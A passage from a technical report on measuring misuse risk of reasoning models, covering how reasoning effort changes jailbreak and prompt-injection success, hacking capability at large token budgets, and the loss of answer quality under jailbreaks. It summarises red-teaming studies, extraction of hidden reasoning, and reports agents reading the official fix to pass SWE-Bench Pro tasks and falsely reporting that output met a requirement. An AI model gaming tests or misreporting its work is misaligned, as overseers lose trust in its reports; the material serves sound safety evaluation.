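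Six of the nine comparisons switch reasoning on and off in the same model: four sizes of Qwen3, the hosted Qwen model and ByteDance's Doubao. The other three compare a reasoning model with a different model that doesn't reason. The largest increase came from one of these three, where one method's success rate rose from 6.5% against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B to 92.0% against a Qwen-based DeepSeek model of the same size. DeepSeek had retrained that model on reasoning examples, which may have weakened its safety training, so the increase may not be due to thinking alone.

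Yang offers two observations about why thinking might make harmful replies more likely. Harmful replies tended to follow longer reasoning, and about a third of them claimed an educational purpose, as if the reasoning had produced a justification for answering. About 80% also contained phrases associated with refusal, which Yang takes as a sign that the model had recognized the request as harmful. That figure is probably too high, because the list of phrases includes ordinary words such as "never" and "is not". The link with length is also hard to interpret, since a model that refuses at once needs little reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a similar link in o1. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in the typical case. Long reasoning may help attacks succeed, but effective attacks may just as easily cause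 long reasoning.

Two smaller results agree with Yang's. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) capped the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models at different lengths. Attack success on StrongREJECT fell as the cap dropped from 1,024 tokens and was lowest with reasoning off. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that, before any attack, the thinking version of the 7-billion-parameter model Pangu-Embedded had a safety score of 75.0%, compared with 99.8% for the non-thinking version.

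Attackers can also target the reasoning process. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that the internal signal behind a refusal weakens as reasoning gets longer.

Ri and colleagues question whether reasoning involves much deliberation about safety. A simple classifier they trained on a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning could predict fairly well whether the model would refuse. When they cut the reasoning off after the first fifth and had the model answer eight times from that point, the answers mostly agreed. In up to a third of cases the reasoning swung between refusing and complying, but most of these swings had no measurable effect on the reply.

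The four models in that study have at most about 20 billion parameters, so a larger model may deliberate more. But an assessor can tell whether the safeguard works only by counting the replies over many runs, not from how careful the reasoning sounds.

### When the attacker can read the reasoning

All the results above that show more reasoning protecting models are based only on the final reply. Wu and colleagues graded the reasoning instead, and the trend reversed in all three of their tests. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20% to 40% as the budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens. On prompt injection, one DeepSeek model's robustness fell from about 90% to below 20%.

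Part of the reason is that small chances add up, as they do over repeated attempts. If each token of reasoning has a small chance of revealing something harmful, longer reasoning is more likely to do so. That chance varies, and may be close to zero once the reasoning has reached a refusal. But for an attacker who can read all of the text, more of it cannot lower the chance of finding something harmful.

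How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who plants an instruction on a web page usually cares about what the model finally does, so a lapse in the reasoning matters less. Someone after a secret key needs to see it only once, and someone asking for dangerous instructions can copy them from the reasoning even if the model refuses in its reply.

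For an open-weight model, or a hosted one that displays its full reasoning, the grader should therefore score both the reasoning and the reply, and the assessor should report a success rate for each. Yang's results may mix the two, because the graders' instructions include an example answer that contains the model's reasoning. Some of the extra "successes" in thinking mode may be harmful text that appears only in the reasoning.

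Hiding the reasoning, as OpenAI does, removes most but not all of this exposure. In a public contest to extract the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini, participants succeeded at least ten times against each model in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Models can also call tools while they reason, in which case a bad decision takes effect before the model replies. When Wu and colleagues simulated this with an open model, its resistance to planted instructions dropped from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The model had no real tools, so the drop may be a different size in commercial agents.

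### Comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, compared three reasoning models with three similar models that don't reason. On average, attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.53% against the others. The averages hide large differences between kinds of attack:

| Kind of attack | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
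|---|---|---|
| Automated search for jailbreaks | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Adversarial text added to the end of a request | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| "Do Anything Now" role-play | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Control codes that can hijack a terminal | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Requests for code that attacks web pages | 33.1% | 4.4% |

The overall advantage depends on how many tests of each kind it includes. Of the 35 tests, 17 were versions of the role-play and only one was the automated search. If each of the seven kinds counts equally, the order reverses, with 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the others. An assessor with a particular attacker in mind should use the row that matches that attacker rather than the average.

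Even a single row can mislead, because the paired models differ in more than reasoning. The automated search succeeded 81.5% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7% against its ordinary counterpart, but in the Llama pair it succeeded less often against the reasoning model (25.9%) than against the ordinary one (48.1%). The two Llama models have 49 and 70 billion parameters and come from different companies, and the ordinary Qwen model is specialized for programming. These results can help someone choose between the models, but they can't show what would happen if a user turned up the effort on one of them.

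### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once one separates switching reasoning on, lengthening it and training a model to reason about safety.

| What the researchers changed | Model | Attack success on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off to on | Qwen3, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning | mostly higher |
| Reasoning off to on | GPT-OSS-20B | lower, with more refusals of harmless requests |
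| More reasoning | o1-preview, o1-mini | lower for known jailbreaks, level when the attacker could reword |
| 100 to 16,000 tokens | 12 open models | level |
| Further training on safety reasoning | Qwen3-8B | 86.9% to 41.0%, with far more refusals of harmless requests |
| Further training on safety reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% to 71.7% |

Ri and colleagues found that three of their four models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests when reasoning was on. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, from the family that OpenAI trained to reason about its safety rules, refused more of both. Between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same verdict with reasoning on or off. So reasoning mostly changed how willing a model was to answer, without making it much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

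The smallest reasoning budget Wu and colleagues tested was 100 tokens, so their flat results for harmful requests are compatible with a jump between no reasoning and a little. The DeepSeek-R1 experiments show such a jump on the WildJailbreak prompts, where attack success stayed high from 1,024 tokens down to 32 and dropped sharply only when reasoning was very short or absent. On StrongREJECT, attack success fell steadily as the budget shrank over the same range. This conflicts with Wu's results, and the different prompts and graders may or may not explain why.

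Safety training can also either raise or lower attack success. Ri and colleagues further trained several models on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policy. This halved attack success against Qwen3-8B, but the model then refused 45.5% of harmless requests, up from 6.0%. The same examples nearly tripled attack success against GPT-OSS-20B, possibly because they overwrote better training that the model already had.

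How the assessor changes the budget also matters. Wu's team and Ri's team cut models off in the middle of their reasoning, which imitates a hard cap, whereas a model at a low effort setting works toward a short answer from the start. The two methods may give different attack success rates at the same number of tokens, so a curve from truncated reasoning should not replace tests of the settings that users can choose.

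### Results for models of 2026

Few independent studies compare effort levels on models released in 2026, and most of those concern prompt injection. The main four are *Safety Paradox*, the test of GPT-5.4-mini, a June study of models from three developers, and a September study of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. None covers GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. Only *Safety Paradox* tests requests for harmful help, and its clearest results are for GPT-5 and GPT-OSS, both released in 2025. Anyone assessing a current model for misuse will probably need to measure *s* themselves.

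In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (June 2026), Hermon, Gupta and colleagues hid questions in documents and checked whether models answered them instead of treating them as text to translate, edit or search. Compared with little or no reasoning, low, medium and high effort raised the share of cases in which the model ignored the hidden question by an average of 6.3, 9.1 and 12.6 percentage points. The pattern was clearest for Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5.4 models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, low effort reduced that share and high effort raised it modestly, so testing only the two ends of the range would have missed the setting where these models were most vulnerable.

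The effect was smaller for GPT-5.6 Terra. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to write prompt injections and tested it against Terra at three effort settings. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of agent tasks, the first try succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. On the benchmark's GitHub tasks, attacks succeeded most often at high effort. Because the attacking model was not retrained for each setting, even this small decline may overstate the protection. Retries made far more difference than effort. With ten tries at high effort, the attacker succeeded 43.6% of the time, more than twice as often as with one try at low effort.

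## Measuring dangerous capability as the budget grows

To estimate *C*(*b*), the success rate of the model without its safeguards, an assessor needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Developers can test such a "helpful-only" version, but outsiders often have to correct the score for refusals instead, and the correction can be large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 48.4% on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals.

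### Drawing and reading a capability curve

A capability curve plots a model's success rate on a set of tasks against its budget. Drawing one doesn't take a separate test at every budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let each run continue up to a high limit and noted how many tokens it had used when it first solved the task. For pass-or-fail tasks, the height of the curve at a budget of *t* tokens is then

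*C*(*t*) = (runs that had succeeded by token *t*) ÷ (all runs).

Suppose three of five runs succeed, after 400,000, 3 million and 20 million tokens. The success rate is then 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million. Evaluators usually plot the budget on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase has the same width.

If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because some of the failed runs only needed more tokens. An assessor who stopped the five runs at 10 million tokens would have recorded three failures, including one run that later succeeded.

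A curve drawn this way can never fall, because a success still counts even if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. As with parallel attempts, this method is appropriate only for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked. For other attackers, the assessor should score the model's last answer.

Reports also differ in which tokens they count. The 200-turn agent run priced earlier uses 400,000 tokens if rereading is excluded and about 20 million if it is included. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) argues that on a logarithmic axis this choice moves a curve sideways without changing its shape, because an agent can reread only a limited amount at each step. Still, "10 million tokens" may mean very different amounts of work in two reports. AISI counts all tokens, while OpenAI plots several of GPT-6 Astra's hacking results against output tokens alone, so those curves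 can't be compared directly with AISI's until the token counts are converted.

### Hacking tasks with 50 million tokens

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular showed how much capability a test can miss when its budget is modest. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each tested leading models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. No model can take in that much text at once, so both used software that condensed the earlier parts of a run as it went on.

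Success rates kept rising as the budgets grew, and newer models gained more than older ones. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a test that stopped at 10 million, those tasks would have seemed beyond the models' ability.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points. The organisation illustrates the stakes with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Under the logarithmic trend:

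- Going from 2 million to 50 million multiplies the budget by 25, which is 4.64 doublings.
- Success rises by 25 points, so each doubling adds 25 ÷ 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points.
- Going from 2 million to 10 million is 2.32 doublings, which add 12.5 points.

A test stopped at 10 million tokens would therefore give a result of about 17.5%. A developer that had decided to add safeguards only if the result reached 20% would release this model without them.

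The same line falls to zero at about 1 million tokens and would not reach 100% until about 400 billion. The real curve must bend somewhere, but two points are too few to locate the bend. An assessor can use the line to estimate values between measured budgets but should trust it much less beyond the largest one. AISI lists forecasting high-budget performance from lower-budget runs among its unsolved problems.

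A single long run is inexpensive, but the cost grows when assessors repeat runs across many tasks. AISI paid about $10 per run on average at the 50-million limit, and less than $60 for the most expensive run. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easier tasks to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. AISI has since used a hacking suite of 71 tasks. At $10 a run, running each of those tasks five times would cost $3,550 for one model at one effort setting.

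AISI says its samples were large enough to show the rise but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely. It also couldn't separate the agent software's contribution from the model's.

### Time horizons

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures hacking ability by the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the strongest models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

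Longer tasks need more tokens. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared how long each task takes a human with the fewest tokens any agent had needed. One-minute tasks took thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks took millions, and week-long tasks took billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

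An attack that uses many tokens can still be economical. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why AI bills rise: models take on larger jobs, or they cost more relative to what a human would charge for the same job. If token use grows only in proportion to the hours a human would need, AI costs the same fraction of a hired hacker's fee for a 20-hour attack as for a one-hour attack.

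The budget also changes how fast models seem to improve. AISI had estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, based on tests limited to 2.5 million tokens. Leaving out any single item kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but AISI ran these checks at the same token limit. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

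The newest estimates are also the least certain. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow hacking suite with only 2.5 million tokens. When a model fails so few tasks, its estimated time horizon depends more on the fitted curve than on its observed results.

### Gains in other fields

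McFadyen and colleagues, who report AISI's work across fields in detail, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks outside hacking. They ran each task ten times. In half of the runs, they told the model after each answer whether it was right. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the largest budget that published tests normally use.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain |
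|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

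The gains in software are small mostly because the starting token budgets were already large. AISI estimates an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 600 times larger barely improved scores. All six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. However, hardly any run came close to using its 10 million tokens, because the researchers' software ended a run once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. A different set-up might have kept the models working productively for longer.

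When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget across ten fresh runs and counted the best, the share of HealthBench conversations with a good answer rose from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, the same change added only 3 points, and three of the newest models did worse because each run was too short for a hard problem. Assessors should therefore test both one long run and several shorter ones before concluding that a model has reached its limit.

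### When to stop

McFadyen and colleagues judge whether a curve has levelled off from its last doubling:

*g* = (*C*(limit) − *C*(half the limit)) ÷ log₁₀ 2.

Here *g* is the current rate of improvement in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat anything below 1 as weak growth. In the example above, the last doubling adds 5.4 points, so *g* is about 18 and the test has stopped much too early. On AISI's hacking puzzles, all ten models were still above the threshold at 50 million tokens.

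AISI is also working on a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more compute no longer extends a model's reach. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if at least two independent runs solve it, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reach can stop growing while the average score still rises, because the model is getting more reliable at tasks it could already do. An assessor who wants to know whether a particular attack is possible can stop raising the budget at that point, but one who needs *C*(*b*) for the risk formula has to continue until the average score levels off too.

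A flat curve can also be a product of the test. *CyberPersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for keeping access to a computer after a break-in, ends every attempt after 40 turns, so extra tokens don't help an agent that has used all its turns. Other tests are too easy. At the lowest effort OpenAI tried, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which requires working attacks on known flaws in a browser component. More effort can't raise that score, and OpenAI suspects that the model's knowledge of old flaws inflated it.

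Running out of tokens does not prove that more would help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model hit the token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. With substantially larger budgets, it solved almost no more tasks, apparently because it used the tokens without making progress.

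Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small budgets, where almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends finding the lowest point as a way to measure capability without overspending.

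That advice can be misleading for a safety test. If tokens for the model in the earlier example cost $0.20 per million, a full 50-million-token run costs $10.

| Budget (tokens) | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8.00 |
| 2.9 million | 7.9% | $0.58 | $7.35 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | $2.00 | $11.43 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10.00 | $33.33 |

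These figures assume that every run uses its whole budget, which somewhat overstates the cost of the large runs. Cost per success is lowest at about 2.9 million tokens. An attacker who can retry freely might well choose that budget, but an assessor who stopped there would report a success rate of 8% for a model that can reach 30%. The assessor would also see no successes on tasks that need 20 million tokens, however many short runs they paid for. Assessors would do better to test up to the plateau, or as near to it as they can afford, and then use cost per success to estimate what an attacker would pay, pricing hard tasks separately.

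Cost per success is also useful for comparing models. Irregular estimated that GPT-6 Astra's cost per success was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same price per token. A test with a fixed dollar budget would therefore show much more of the newer model's ability.

### What changes when only the effort setting changes

The main limit of AISI's evidence is that it varies total tokens, not the effort setting. In the cross-field study, McFadyen and colleagues kept effort at high for OpenAI's models and xhigh for Anthropic's, and allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. Their curves show what a longer run adds, but not what a user gains by raising effort from low to max.

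Several studies from autumn 2026 vary only reasoning effort. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to misuse. Agents were given the source code of real programs and had to find an input that would trigger a chosen branch deep inside, a skill used in finding security flaws. *CaveBench* (2026) tests reasoning about physical experiments from images. In *CLASHarness* (2026) agents operate a computer, and in *LOLPlay* (2026) they play the video game League of Legends in real time.

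| Study | Model | Lowest effort tested | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, with feedback | GLM-5.1 | 25.0% | 38.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, without feedback | GLM-5.1 | 6.7% | 18.3% |
| *CaveBench* | OpenAI's Sol | 59.5% | 74.0% |
| *CaveBench* | Google's Gemini | 15.5% | 8.0% |
| *CLASHarness* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.5% | 3.0% |
| *LOLPlay* | GPT-6 Astra | 25.0% | 16.7% |

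On the security task, the highest setting nearly tripled the success rate without feedback. That increase is only seven more tasks solved out of 60, so chance may account for part of it.

In *CLASHarness*, five of the ten models improved significantly with high effort, four did not change, and Gemini 3.5 Flash got worse. Gemini declined because repetitive reasoning used up its steps, and it reached the 20-step limit in 91.9% of its failed rounds. A tight step limit can thus make the highest effort setting look like the least capable one. In the video game, GPT-6 Astra took more than twice as long to respond at high effort and may have failed some tasks because it was slow. That delay would not matter to someone writing an exploit with no time pressure.

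Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, testing eight models on mathematics, science questions and two sets of software tasks. Higher effort often raised the total score, but not at every step. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh it solved five tasks it had failed at high, but failed eight it had solved. Each task ran only once, and in a follow-up with four runs per task, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. The drop therefore doesn't prove that xhigh is worse, but an assessor can't assume that the top setting gives the best score.

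Results from developers are just as uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high effort rather than max. But according to a summary of the same document by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), the model's score on a hard coding test rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at max, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% or 6% throughout.

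Effort also changes how many calls an agent makes. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve at every setting, Sun and colleagues found that it averaged 14.7 calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. An agent with a fixed token limit may therefore reach it sooner at higher effort. But turning reasoning off doesn't always save computation. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much.

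Some of the improvement in scores at higher effort comes from cheating. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro contained the history of each program, including the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Assessors should read some transcripts at each setting before they treat a rising score as evidence of rising capability.

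An attacker can change the effort setting between attempts. Sun and colleagues tried starting at the lowest effort and moving to the highest only if an outside check showed that the first attempt had failed. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% at fixed top effort to 88.6%, and cut the cost by 17.4%. Any second attempt would have brought some of that gain in success rate. But a hacker can do the necessary check by running an exploit to see whether it works. For such tasks, the assessor should also report the share solved at one or more effort levels in the grid.

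### When an agent cannot check its own work

AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its work. If an exploit fails when the agent runs it, the agent can try another. Without such a signal, a model may keep refining a wrong answer or give up a right one. McFadyen and colleagues saw this on HealthBench. When they scored the first or last answer instead of the best, scores dropped most on HealthBench, because models often found a good answer and then moved away from it. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models can run the code, scores didn't drop.

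Their feedback experiment supports the same conclusion. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, further answers added 25.2 points if the models learned whether each one was correct and 9.3 points if they didn't. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where they could run code, the feedback made no significant difference to eventual success. In Shi and colleagues' tests of agents, a tool that reported how close an input had come to its target raised the average success rate of seven models from 19.3% to 36.4%. The strongest model, Qwen3.8-Max, improved only from 50.0% to 55.0%, so better models may depend less on outside help.

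Self-checking can also fail. In Sun's study, agents checked their work more at higher effort, both on tasks they passed and on tasks they failed. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol passed at low effort. At its highest setting, it reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed that requirement when graded.

Much less evidence has been published for biology. OpenAI has tried parallel attempts in some biology tests of GPT-5, but its report on GPT-6 Astra gives mostly single scores. One test asks the model to predict which altered virus shells will package successfully. Astra scored 0.528, below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.600. Without a curve of score against compute, a reader can't tell whether the score had levelled off or would have crossed the threshold with more compute.

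Results from other fields suggest that whether longer runs help will depend on the kind of biology. Much computational work resembles programming, since the agent can run its code and compare the output with known data. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, Astra rebuilt biological AI models from published papers and reached 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer runs may well help with such tasks. Laboratory advice is closer to HealthBench, because checking it requires an experiment that takes days and needs equipment, and using more tokens can't replace that experiment.

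Laboratory advice may still be dangerous at large budgets. OpenAI expects that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, in which the attacker does the experiment and tells the model what went wrong. This gives the model feedback it otherwise lacks, so the budget that matters is the number of rounds. A test that asks each question once can't measure the effect of more rounds, even at max effort. The assessor would have to use a harmless procedure, return realistic results after each answer, and plot success against the number of rounds.

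## Measuring how useful the output of a successful attack is

An attack can get past the safeguards and still produce a poor answer. Someone attacking a hosted model often has to disguise the request, which can make it harder for the model to answer well. The jailbreak tax, *t*(*b*), measures the resulting loss in answer quality.

### Complying without helping

Researchers disagree about what makes a jailbreak successful. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some studies require only that the model doesn't explicitly refuse, while others require a serious attempt at an answer, or an answer that achieves the harmful purpose. The same attack can score very differently under these definitions, which is one reason Maple's team couldn't reproduce some published success rates.

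A reply that isn't a refusal can still be false or too vague to use. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) found that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations. A jailbroken model can also make mistakes it would not otherwise make. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an arithmetic problem about two workers paid in cargo. The model correctly found that one would earn 20 kilograms more than the other. When the researchers changed the cargo to drugs, the model refused. Under a jailbreak it answered with full working, but it misapplied the pay rises and arrived at 7 kilograms. A grader checking only for compliance would count this wrong answer as a successful attack.

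Removing a model's refusals by training can cause a similar problem. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning to obey harmful requests appeared to comply even when they couldn't do the task. When asked about things that don't exist, they nearly always made up an answer. A refusal rate of zero on a retrained open-weight model therefore doesn't show that *t* is zero. The assessor also has to check that retraining didn't reduce the model's abilities, as OpenAI did with a science benchmark when it retrained gpt-oss.

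Maple and colleagues give each reply two scores from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures whether the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable. "Enablement" measures whether it would help someone carry out the act, with 0 for no help, 1 for background or common knowledge, and 2 for specific information that a person could act on. A reply that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it scores 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement, while one that cheerfully agrees but offers nothing usable scores 2 for legitimization and 0 for enablement. Enablement is the score that matters for misuse risk, so a grader who judges by tone will get both of these cases wrong.

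### How to calculate the tax

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) suggested that jailbreaks damage a model's performance. To separate ability from willingness, the researchers applied jailbreaks to an unaligned model, which answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that made safety-trained models more willing to answer tended to make the unaligned model's answers worse.

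Nikolić and colleagues turned the idea into a measure. Baseline utility is the share of questions that the unrestricted model answers correctly. Jailbroken utility is the share of correct answers among the questions that the model answers under the jailbreak, leaving out those it refuses. The tax is then

*t* = (baseline utility − jailbroken utility) ÷ baseline utility.

Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 questions right with its safeguards removed. With its safeguards on and a jailbreak applied, it refuses 100 of the 200 questions and gets 60 of the other 100 right.

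- Baseline utility is 160 ÷ 200 = 80%.
- The attack success rate, *s*, is 100 ÷ 200 = 50%.
- Jailbroken utility is 60 ÷ 100 = 60%.
- The tax, *t*, is (80 − 60) ÷ 80 = 25%.
- The chance of useful help is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 30%, which matches the 60 correct answers out of 200.

Leaving out the refusals matters because *s* already accounts for them. An assessor who divided the 60 correct answers by all 200 questions would get a tax of 62.5%. Multiplying by *s* would then give a 15% chance of useful help, half the true figure.

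In this example *C* × (1 − *t*) is 60%, which is the jailbroken utility. An assessor who can grade jailbroken answers to the task itself can use that number without calculating a tax. The tax is useful when nobody can grade those answers safely or reliably. The assessor can then take *C* from the unrestricted model and estimate *t* on other questions.

### Why researchers use harmless questions

Only an expert can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work. Outsiders who lack an unrestricted version of the model also can't tell how good its answer would have been without the jailbreak. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by taking harmless questions with known answers and making models treat them as harmful. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school mathematics problems, and some competition mathematics.

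The researchers tried three ways of making the models refuse. First, they instructed the models not to answer questions on the subject, which led Llama 3.1 70B to refuse more than 99% of the school mathematics questions. Second, they fine-tuned the model to refuse. Third, they reworded mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training would make it refuse. Because strange wording might itself cause errors, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept a harmful question only if the model could answer its fantasy version.

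The tax for the eight jailbreaks tested ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Attacks that left the question intact usually reduced accuracy only slightly, and the largest losses came from attacks in which another model rewrote the request. A high success rate didn't mean a low tax. Some attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the reworded problems, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. An attack that cancelled the instruction to refuse restored the model's full performance, so the refusal training did not cause the loss.

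This method assumes that a jailbreak reduces the model's performance as much on a harmful task as on a harmless one. The true loss could be larger, because a model trained to give safe completions may leave out the dangerous detail even when it answers, and a mathematics problem has no such detail to leave out. The loss could also be smaller, because a real attacker can ask follow-up questions, compare several answers and correct some of the errors.

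### Anthropic's test of 28 jailbreaks

The most detailed evidence on newer models comes from Anthropic. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., May 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, expert testers at the British and American government institutes, and published research. The researchers compared each model's accuracy with and without each jailbreak on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology.

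A determined attacker would adjust the wording to get the best answers, so the researchers combined every jailbreak with ten prompting strategies. These included requesting an immediate answer, having the model explain its reasoning, and having it criticize its first attempt. The researchers kept the best score for each combination of model, jailbreak and question set. No strategy scored highest in more than about 20% of the 840 combinations, and using only one would have understated accuracy by several points for most jailbreaks. The weakest models most often did best when asked for an immediate answer, and the strongest when given instructions in several steps.

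| Model | Average share of performance lost |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.7% |

Zhu and colleagues report the first and last of these averages, and the others follow from their published scores.

This is partly because most of the jailbreaks encode the text, and stronger models are better at decoding it. In the transcripts the researchers examined, models that decoded the question correctly were much more likely to answer it correctly. Opus 4.5 could read some encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not.

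Nikolić and colleagues found no such benefit from a stronger model. The jailbreak tax was about as high on the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions. The two studies' results may differ because they used different attacks. A capable model can fully decode an encoded question, but it can't recover a detail that another model lost when rewriting the question. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also used models from different developers and generations.

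The averages are a poor estimate of how much performance a real attacker would lose, because most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers and an attacker would choose one that does. The strongest attack in the study barely reduced performance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that when developers argue that a model is safe to release, they shouldn't count on jailbreaks making it less capable.

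Accuracy is calculated over every question in a set, so a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The reported loss for these questions is therefore an upper limit on *t* as Nikolić and colleagues define it. Multiplying that loss by a separate estimate of *s* may count some refusals twice.

The multiple-choice format, by contrast, can understate the loss, because a model that understood nothing could still guess. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, a loss of 39%. Guessing alone would score about 25%, so Haiku lost 25.5 of the 39.6 points it had scored above chance, or 64%. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the same correction raises the loss only from 5.5% to 7.6%. A model asked for a written plan has no options to guess from, so the loss on open-ended requests may be much higher for weak models.

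### Separating effort from the stronger model

The drop from 33.1% to 7.7% is between a small model and a large one that also had more time to think. Zhu and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 in their standard set-up and at maximum thinking effort, so we can compare effort levels within a single model.

| Question set | Standard: no jailbreak | Standard: jailbroken | Loss | Maximum: no jailbreak | Maximum: jailbroken | Loss |
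|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
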